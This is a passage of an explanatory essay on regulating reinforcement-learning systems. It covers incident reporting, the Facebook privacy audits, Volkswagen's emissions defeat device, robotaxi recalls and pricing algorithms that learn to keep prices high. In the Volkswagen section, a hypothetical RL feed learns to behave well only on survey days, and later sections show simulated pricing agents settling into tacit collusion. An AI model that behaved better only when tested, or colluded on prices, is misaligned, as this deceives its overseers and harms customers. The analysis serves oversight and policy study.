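The EU has gone further with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, from routers to phone apps. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due about a month later. The Act set these duties to start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements to start on 11 December 2027. It is too early to measure results, but the Act resembles the provision for which Kesari found one of the larger effects in that the reports go to specialists.

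For RL systems, it is hard to decide what firms should report. A firm can say when a database was stolen, but not when a system's performance began a slow decline, and incident reports on medical AI miss declines of this kind. The Cyber Resilience Act's duties would apply if an attacker exploited a flaw in a product to corrupt the feedback it learned from, but not if the manufacturer chose a bad reward. A reporting rule for RL could borrow a trigger from the Reward Report and require a notice when an oversight metric crosses a threshold. A regulator should expect reports to increase at first even if the rule works.

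### Facebook's clean assessments

Breach notices depend on a firm admitting that something has gone wrong. A regulator can also order regular outside checks. The FTC's 2011 settlement of a privacy case against Facebook, which became final in August 2012, required an independent assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC examined the two years to 11 February 2017 and found that Facebook's privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness".

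During part of that period, Facebook data was reaching Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, through a personality quiz app that also collected information about its users' friends. EPIC, a privacy group, says the collection ran from 2014 to 2016 and affected 87 million users. Facebook had learned of the transfer before PwC finished its work. It isn't clear whether anyone told PwC, and the public version of the assessment is heavily redacted.

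PwC's opinion covered the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*. Facebook described its controls, and PwC judged whether they were operating. The harm took place at an outside developer, where a control could operate as described and still fail to protect anyone. Auditors under the DSA have the same problem when they rely on a platform's own benchmarks.

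Despite numerous complaints, the FTC did not charge Facebook with violating the order until 2019, according to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*. It reopened its investigation after journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee made the transfer public. PwC's next assessment did find faults, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, but by then PwC knew from the public disclosures which problems to look for.

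The order still allowed the FTC to fine Facebook, which it generally can't do for a company's first deception of this kind. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken the order by deceiving users about their privacy settings and doing too little about apps that violated its policies, and imposed a $5 billion penalty. The new order requires the assessor to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on management's assertions.

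An order about a reward could fail in the same way if it required a "reasonable process for reviewing rewards" and had an assessor check that process. Meta's housing settlement was more concrete, because Guidehouse could recalculate the variance of each ad. But that settlement covered a result that Meta could measure on its own systems. An assessor studying how a feed affects people outside the app, such as at school or during sleep, would again need information that the company doesn't hold.

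### Volkswagen and the fixed test

Emissions testing at least has a numerical limit and official laboratories. Inspectors put a car on rollers, run it through a published schedule of speeds and measure the exhaust. Volkswagen's diesels passed because their software detected the test from signals such as speed, steering-wheel position and the length of the drive. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

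The people who exposed this hoped to show that diesels could be clean. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, recounts that tests in Europe had found high emissions on the road, and that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to prove to European legislators that cars built for stricter American limits emitted less. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the spring of 2013.

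The team used a portable emissions measurement system that fits in the back of a car (West Virginia University, 2017) and samples the exhaust while someone drives. The routes covered a variety of driving conditions in California, and one car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers in a California government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, so ordinary driving couldn't explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

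The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already checked cars in use, but only a few dozen a year, and had found nothing wrong. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator kept testing and found little improvement. The two agencies then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until Volkswagen explained the results, and its engineers confessed on 3 September 2015. The cheating software was in 11 million cars worldwide, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*.

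Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but a fixed test rewards the same behaviour in anything that optimises. Suppose that running clean costs $c$ per drive, failing a test costs $F$, and $p(x)$ is the chance that a drive with observable features $x$ is a test. Running clean then pays only when

$$p(x)\,F>c$$

Let $c=1$ and $F=1{,}000$, and let one drive in 500 be a test. If tests look like any other drive, $p(x)$ is 1/500 everywhere. Running dirty then saves 1 per drive but carries an expected penalty of 2, so running clean is always the better choice. If tests are recognisable, with the same number of tests and the same penalty, $p(x)$ is 1 during a test and 0 otherwise, so running clean is the better choice only on the one drive in 500 that is a test.

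An RL system could learn to behave differently during a test without anyone planning it. Suppose a regulator surveys the video app's users about regret every Sunday, and the developers subtract a large penalty from the reward when the survey goes badly. If the system can observe the day of the week, it may learn to show video B on Sundays and video A on other days. No engineer would have written that rule, so an inspector would not find it in the code. This can happen only if the test result affects training and the system can tell the test apart from ordinary use. Both conditions can arise fairly easily by accident. For example, developers who fail a test usually retrain until they pass, so the result affects training.

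Surveys on random days would remove the incentive in this example. The law can also help. US rules define a "defeat device" largely by its effect, as a part or program that weakens emissions controls in normal driving, with some exceptions. Regulators therefore don't have to prove intent. A similar definition for RL could cover any system that behaves materially worse in ordinary use than in its approval test.

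On-road testing also worked because researchers could rent or borrow a car and measure its exhaust without Volkswagen's help. Outsiders can't attach comparable measuring equipment to most RL systems. For a feed, the nearest equivalent is a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X, installed by volunteers who scroll as usual. It could record what the feed shows real people, and a platform would find it harder to recognise than an auditor's automated accounts. It would still not measure regret, so auditors would have to ask the volunteers the next morning whether they regretted what they had viewed.

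## Driverless cars: permits, incident reports and recalls

Bystanders can film driverless cars making mistakes, so regulators learn about some faults without the company's help. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator, requires companies to report crashes and can press for a recall. States can restrict or withdraw a company's permit. Regulators can do all this without examining a reward function, although several of the faults arose because the software prioritized one goal over another.

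### Adding a reward to imitation

The simplest way to train driving software is to have it copy human drivers. This works well in situations that drivers meet every day and badly in rare ones, because the software has few examples to copy. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published a remedy in 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with RL, using over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their objective was

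$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first part is the usual discounted reward. The second rises when $\pi$, the rule for choosing actions that the software is learning, gives a high probability to what the human drivers in the dataset $D$ actually did, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The reward at each step was

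$$R=\min(d_c-1,\;0)+\text{clip}(-1-d_e,\;-2,\;0)$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_e$ is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second term between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle therefore loses 0.6 points, and a car that touches it loses 1. A car a metre or more off the road loses 2. With these default settings, the penalty per step for leaving the road can be twice the penalty for a collision, and probably no one would defend that trade-off in public. The reward has no term for progress, comfort or red lights, because the researchers relied on imitation for those.

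Each method was trained on the hardest tenth of the driving segments and tested in simulation. A failure is a ten-second segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. Progress is the distance the car covers as a share of the distance the human driver covered.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain copying | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
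| Imitation practised in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation plus RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

Adding RL cut failures in the hardest segments by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Across all segments it brought no improvement, and the car covered less ground. Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each of these two methods by cause. Another road user ran into the car in 15 of the failures with RL and 6 of those without. The simulated traffic replayed recorded tracks and couldn't brake, so some of these collisions would not happen on a real street. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the car less safe.

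Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's driving model by RL in simulation, with a second model, the Critic, that flags poor driving. Separate software in the car checks each path the driving model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic looks for unsafe, unlawful, jerky and uncomfortable driving, and that the separate layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws as a "hard backstop". This layer is itself partly AI and uses techniques such as RL.

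Waymo has not published its current reward weights, and its competitors are no more open. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a paper on simulating cities for driving software, names four reward terms from public research (safety, progress, comfort and staying centred in the lane) but makes clear they are not its developers' own training setup. Academic methods have also moved on, and *DriveZero* (2026) describes research in which simulated cars learn by driving among other learning cars, with little or no human data. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a robotaxi's misbehaviour comes from the reward, the perception system or a handwritten rule.

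### Tesla's rolling stops

The cause of one early recall was clear because Tesla had designed the behaviour that led to it. Full Self-Driving (Beta) is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. In October 2020, Tesla gave its early users a function that let the car roll through some stop signs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed, lists seven conditions for the car to do this. The owner had to enable the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at under 5.6 mph. The car also had to have good visibility and detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, and every road at the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

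Tesla knew of no crash that the function had caused, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). He may have been right about the risk, since many careful drivers roll through empty junctions, but traffic law requires a full stop. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided to disable the function the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars. *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022), a recall-tracking page, shows a completion rate of 100%, which is easy to reach when the repair is sent over the air.

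The repair was simple because engineers had written the rolling stop as a separate function that could be switched off. A network that imitates people could learn rolling stops from its training data, and there would be no separate function to disable. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars at NHTSA's request, and incomplete stops were again among the faults (Fortune, 2023). Tesla had promised to keep the rolling-stop function disabled in later versions, so these stops probably had another cause.

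### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved.

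The features that favoured priority vehicles existed before the fault. A new way of predicting traffic made them cause harm, so a regulator who approved an objective and then checked only for changes to it would have missed this update.

Waymo updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped. It decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The gap between repair and recall was longer in an earlier case, which involved collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates from May 2025 and covers software that Waymo had replaced the previous November. In both cases the recall put the fault on the public record but didn't produce the repair. NHTSA's investigators may have hastened the school-bus repair, since they opened a case in October. Topka, who directs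 the agency's defects office, also emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall.

The evidence that the repair worked is poor. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo said the updates were in place, according to The Robot Report. The NTSB is investigating another incident there, from January 2026. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the violations it knew of had come after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

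Waymo replies that its cars have received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but not every incident leads to a citation. Waymo found the first known incident, in September 2025, through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it.

### Making one mistake cost more

The obvious response to a fault like this is to raise the penalty for it. An invented example shows the side effect. A car has stopped behind a school bus and estimates the probability $q$ that children are still boarding. If it drives on while they are boarding, it loses $W$ points. If it waits when nobody is boarding, it blocks traffic and loses 1 point. Waiting is the better choice when

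$$q\,W>1-q,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\frac{1}{1+W}$$

Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 such buses. The car estimates $q$ at 50% in 100 cases, 5% in 300 and 0.5% in 600, and these estimates are right on average. Children are then boarding in 50, 15 and 3 of these cases, respectively.

| Penalty $W$ | Car waits if $q$ is above | Illegal passes | Needless blockages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 10% | 18 | 50 |
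| 49 | 2% | 3 | 335 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0 | 932 |

Raising the penalty from 9 to 49 prevents 15 illegal passes and causes 285 more blockages, or 19 for each pass prevented. Raising it to 999 prevents the last three illegal passes but causes 199 more blockages for each one. A hard constraint against moving whenever a bus might be loading would give the same result as the last row.

Blockages can be dangerous too. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that robotaxis had obstructed its crews dozens of times. This is a good reason to have features that favour priority vehicles. A regulator who counts only illegal passes would miss blockages and see steady improvement from the first row of the table to the last.

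Better perception eases the trade-off. Suppose an improved system could divide the 300 cases at 5% into 20 cases at 70% and 280 at about 0.4%. With a penalty of 49, the fleet would make 4 illegal passes and cause 56 needless blockages. That is almost as few passes as before, with about a sixth as many blockages.

### Recalls without a repair

Waymo's recalls in 2026 relied more on keeping cars away from hazards. On 20 April an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stopped its cars that same day from driving at times and in places where they might meet a flooded high-speed road. Waymo was still working on a final repair when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA replied that the company would have to amend its report to describe one.

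In April and May, 13 Waymo cars drove into closed freeway work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zones, prioritised the wrong hazards, or both. In the Bay Area, the cars had driven between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, improved their recognition of construction zones, gave the zones more weight relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It also gave its remote staff more ways to help. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as Waymo's sixth recall.

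After the June update, Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars without a repair ready and is keeping them off freeways for now. The counts don't show whether the June update helped, because Waymo has not published how many work zones its cars passed before and after it.

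The other recall filed that day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

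### California's permits

In a recall, the company remains in charge of the remedy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has a stronger power, because nobody may run driverless cars in the state without its permit.

The DMV used that power against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in 2023. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It found the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video Cruise first showed DMV officials ended before the dragging.

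Lawyers hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to show regulators the whole video, but that connection problems sometimes interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. These sums were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. Losing the permit did far more damage, since Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

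The DMV's order against Waymo was narrower. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) says the order covers both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits. The order stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

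Waymo says that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries and that it is working with the DMV to resume service (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It has also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, which California can't regulate (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The DMV acted within a week, whereas NHTSA took nearly a year after the school-bus recall to open its inquiry into the repair. Officials could issue the order without knowing why the cars entered the work zones, because anyone can check compliance from an overpass. Some passengers will now travel by slower streets or with a human driver. If Waymo's cars also crash less than human drivers on freeways, the ban may protect road workers but put passengers at more risk, and public data don't seem to show which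 effect is larger.

| Event | What the company changed | How the change reached the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla, rolling stops, 2022 | Disabled the function | Handwritten rule removed |
| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | Car stays still after certain crashes | Probably a rule outside the learned part |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Staying stopped outranks clearing the way | New priority; method not public |
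| Waymo, floods, May 2026 | No driving where a fast road may flood | Restricted area |
| Waymo, work zones, June 2026 | Better recognition, new priority, lower speed | Perception and priority; method not public |
| Waymo, closed lanes, November 2026 | No freeways | Restricted area |

Waymo may have set the new priorities by changing a reward weight, adding a constraint or editing a rule, and its recall reports don't specify which. Manufacturers are legally required to describe only the defect and the remedy, so a company can change its reward, or leave a bad one alone, without telling NHTSA. NHTSA could add a question to the recall form about whether the remedy changed a training objective, which would take little effort.

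The Cruise and school-bus cases also have a common cause. Each company wanted its cars not to obstruct others, and in each case a car moved out of the way when it should have stayed still. Anyone designing a reward function for driving could learn from this, but no regulator appears to have connected the two cases.

### What crash reports leave out

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes if an automated driving system, or an advanced driver-assistance system such as Tesla's, was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. Companies that run driverless fleets must also file monthly reports of minor crashes that cause more than $1,000 in damage.

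In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, and NHTSA received the required report five days later and opened an investigation. An incident report changes a car's behaviour only if it leads to an investigation and the investigation leads to a repair.

The order requires reports of crashes, but not of bad driving that doesn't lead to one. None of the eleven drives into closed lanes caused a collision, so none would have required a report. The same is true of the school bus incidents. NHTSA's file on that investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as what prompted it, about a month after Waymo's own monitoring had picked up the first event. A duty to report listed violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or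 blocking a fire engine, would have closed this gap. A California law due to start in July 2026 partly closes it by letting police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company must then pass the notice to the DMV, but this covers only violations that police see.

The order doesn't collect miles driven either, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it alone. Companies can also keep parts of their crash descriptions confidential. NHTSA warns against using the data to compare manufacturers, partly because a robotaxi company has detailed records of every collision, however minor, while a maker of privately owned cars may never learn that one happened.

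### Do the cars crash less than people?

Fortune reported in November 2026 that, in Waymo's latest analysis, the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The crash counts come from the reports Waymo files under the Standing General Order, and Waymo supplies the mileage itself. The human rate comes from police records in the areas where Waymo operates, adjusted for the roads its cars use and for crashes not reported to the police.

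That last adjustment makes human drivers look worse, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. A federal estimate suggests police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. If human drivers actually have 100 injury crashes for every 18 of Waymo's, police would have recorded 68 of those 100, which is still far more than 18.

Waymo chose the method and did the calculation, though outsiders can recount the crashes from public data. In a 2024 study, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues used liability insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. The result is similar, though it measures something slightly different because claims depend partly on who was at fault. The study is only partly independent,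 because some of its authors worked for Waymo. Nobody outside the company appears to have published an analysis on the scale of 270 million miles.

The evidence that these cars cause fewer injuries than average drivers is strong, but it has gaps. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect roughly three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. The injury figure also averages over years of software releases, and a fault in one release that causes no crashes, like the one with the school buses, doesn't change it.

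### The British standard

Waymo compares its cars with an average driver on a slide of crash figures in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). That average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall.

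To authorise a vehicle in Britain, the government must find that it can drive itself safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules, so illegal driving counts against a vehicle even when nobody crashes. Before Waymo's safety board decided on the school-bus recall, it reviewed how often human drivers pass buses illegally. That comparison would be a poor defence in Britain, because a careful and competent driver doesn't pass buses illegally.

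The Act makes one company answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives, and lets the regulator order changes, impose fines, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It also makes it a crime for that company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, so British prosecutors could charge a specific offence in a case like Cruise's. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026, so there are no results to compare with California's.

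"Careful and competent" still has no numerical definition, and the Santa Monica crash shows how much can depend on its meaning. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That is a good argument about reaction time, but a careful driver might already have been going at 10 mph, because it was drop-off time near a school and double-parked cars hid the pavement. A reward that penalises only collisions and near-collisions does less to train a car to slow down before it can see the child.

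## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Nobody can tell from a price alone whether competition set it. Suppose two shops each use an RL system rewarded only for its own shop's profit. A regulator who read both reward functions would find nothing wrong with either, because competition depends on firms pursuing their own profit. Yet in simulations, such systems have often settled on prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

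### Two sellers and sixty customers

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment with a simple market. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and each picks a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty customers will each pay up to 4 for one unit. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal. The table gives one seller's profit at three of the prices.

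| Own price | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

If the sellers meet only once, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is down to 2. If they meet repeatedly, they can hold the price at 4, as long as cutting the price leads to lower profits later. The algorithm in the experiment had learned such a strategy by playing against other algorithms. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last round, or if both charged 1. After any other pair of prices, it charges 1.

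When two copies of it meet and one is made to cut its price to 3, that seller earns 180. Both then charge 1 for a round, earn 30 each, and go back to 4. With discount factor $\gamma$, the cut pays only if

$$180+30\gamma>120+120\gamma,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad\gamma<\tfrac{2}{3}$$

At $\gamma=0.95$, cutting the price is worth 208.5 over the two rounds and staying at 4 is worth 234, so a patient seller stays at 4, while one that considers only immediate profit would undercut. Designers choose how far ahead the seller plans, and that choice can therefore determine what customers pay.

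### How Q-learning finds the high price

Most of the research uses Q-learning, one of the simplest RL methods. The system keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. Here the state is the pair of prices from the last round. After each round the system revises only the entry it has just used:

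$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest experience, which is the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the latest experience counts.

Suppose both sellers charge 4, which is worth $120/(1-0.95)=2{,}400$ if it lasts forever, and the rival follows the strategy above. One seller's table wrongly values a cut to 3 at 2,500, so the seller tries it. It earns 180 and lands in a state worth $30+0.95\times2{,}400=2{,}310$. With $\alpha=0.15$, the estimate falls to

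$$0.85\times2{,}500+0.15\times(180+0.95\times2{,}310)\approx2{,}481$$

After ten such trials it drops below 2,400, and the seller stops undercutting. Nobody has programmed a threat or an agreement, and the finished table contains only estimates of profit. (The example is simpler than a real market because the rival's strategy stays fixed. When both sellers are learning, the value of each price keeps shifting, and no theorem guarantees that they will settle anywhere.)

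### What the 2020 experiment found

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let both sellers learn at once. Their sellers offer slightly different products, so a small price cut wins some of the rival's customers but not all. Each seller chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly price, and remembers the prices both charged in the previous round. That gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries for each seller. The sellers pick prices at random at first, then gradually rely more on their tables. A session ends when neither seller's best action in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds.

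They measured the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}$$

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, the gain ranged from 70% to 90%. The table shows how it changed in variations on one of these settings, with 1,000 sessions for each.

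| Market | Profit gain |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical sellers, $\gamma=0.95$ | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are half the other's | 76% |
| Demand varies at random (larger swings) | 70% |
| Two sellers, $\gamma=0.35$ | 16% |

The last figure is close to what competition would give, since rounding to the nearest of the 15 prices can by itself produce a gain of about 12%. The gain was also small when the sellers had no memory and so could not react to a price cut.

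High prices might mean that the systems had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the seller that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish each other for undercutting, which economists call collusion.

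### Too slow to matter?

Learning took about 850,000 rounds at the midpoint of the settings tested, which would take 97 years for a seller that changes its price every hour. Firms could train their systems in simulation first, but they would have to simulate their rivals too. It is also unclear whether firms use Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, finds little evidence that it is widespread in pricing, but Normann and colleagues cite a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. The survey also cites work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they kept experimenting often enough.

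Newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table with two neural networks, one that estimates how profitable each price is and one that chooses the price. A table treats 1.50 and 1.51 as unrelated actions, but the networks also learn something about 1.51 when they try 1.50. In much the same market, these sellers could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, or about six years at one round an hour. In 36% of cases, the rival's reaction made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut was profitable, but typically by only a few hundredths of a percent. Six years is still a long time, and few firms go that long with steady demand and no new competitors, the conditions Frick tested.

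### Does punishment hold the prices up?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the high prices but challenged the explanation for them. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the 2020 market, stopped all learning, and then tested the finished strategies. Prices averaged about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The forced price cut had the same effect as before and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

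They then forced one seller to raise its price. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price just as it had after an undercut, although a rival that was punishing undercutting would have little reason to respond to a price rise this way. In nine out of ten pairs, the two strategies led back to the same prices from all 225 possible states, so high prices would return after any disturbance. Pairs of random tables, which had learned nothing, also returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, though more slowly.

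The sellers also did badly against a rival that actually punished undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a strategy that starts at a high price and switches permanently to the competitive price once the other seller undercuts it. Of the 2,048 trained sellers, 77% undercut it within four rounds and ended up in a permanent price war.

Finally, they calculated the most profitable response to each seller's final strategy. Switching to it would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The one-round cut fails because the seller returns immediately to its old strategy. A better strategy takes the rival's reaction into account and keeps adjusting. By this account, prices stay high because the sellers have stopped experimenting and never discover the more profitable strategy.

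This is good evidence against reading the price-cut test as proof of a threat, but the disagreement isn't settled. Calvano and colleagues found that each seller was responding optimally to the other in about half of their sessions, but the new audit found only one such pair in 1,024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single-step deviations. They also trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million rounds rather than until behaviour settled. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best response gained 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to show how much the stopping rule matters.

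Their other main result is that the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, close to the competitive level, when they matched sellers from different training runs. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop in profit gain, from 85% to about 20%, but they let the sellers keep learning, and profits partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Independently trained systems would therefore probably price competitively at first in a real market, and regularly changing who competes with whom would help keep prices competitive.

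A common supplier could undo that protection. Two copies of Normann and colleagues' algorithm hold the top price from the start, so if a vendor sold one trained system to every shop in a town, the copies would not need time to adapt to each other. The vendor would not need to pass confidential data between the shops either.

People can also stop algorithms from keeping prices high. Normann and colleagues gave 200 participants the option of using their algorithm, either to set prices itself or to give advice they could overrule. Another 100 participants set prices unaided. By the fifth and last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, partly because people undercut the algorithm or overrode its advice. An experienced pricing manager might be more patient than a participant in five laboratory games.

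### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations don't announce buying it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour that software would produce. Most of these changes came around the time the software became available. Stations that buy software may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how well they are run. To reduce this problem, the study used adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

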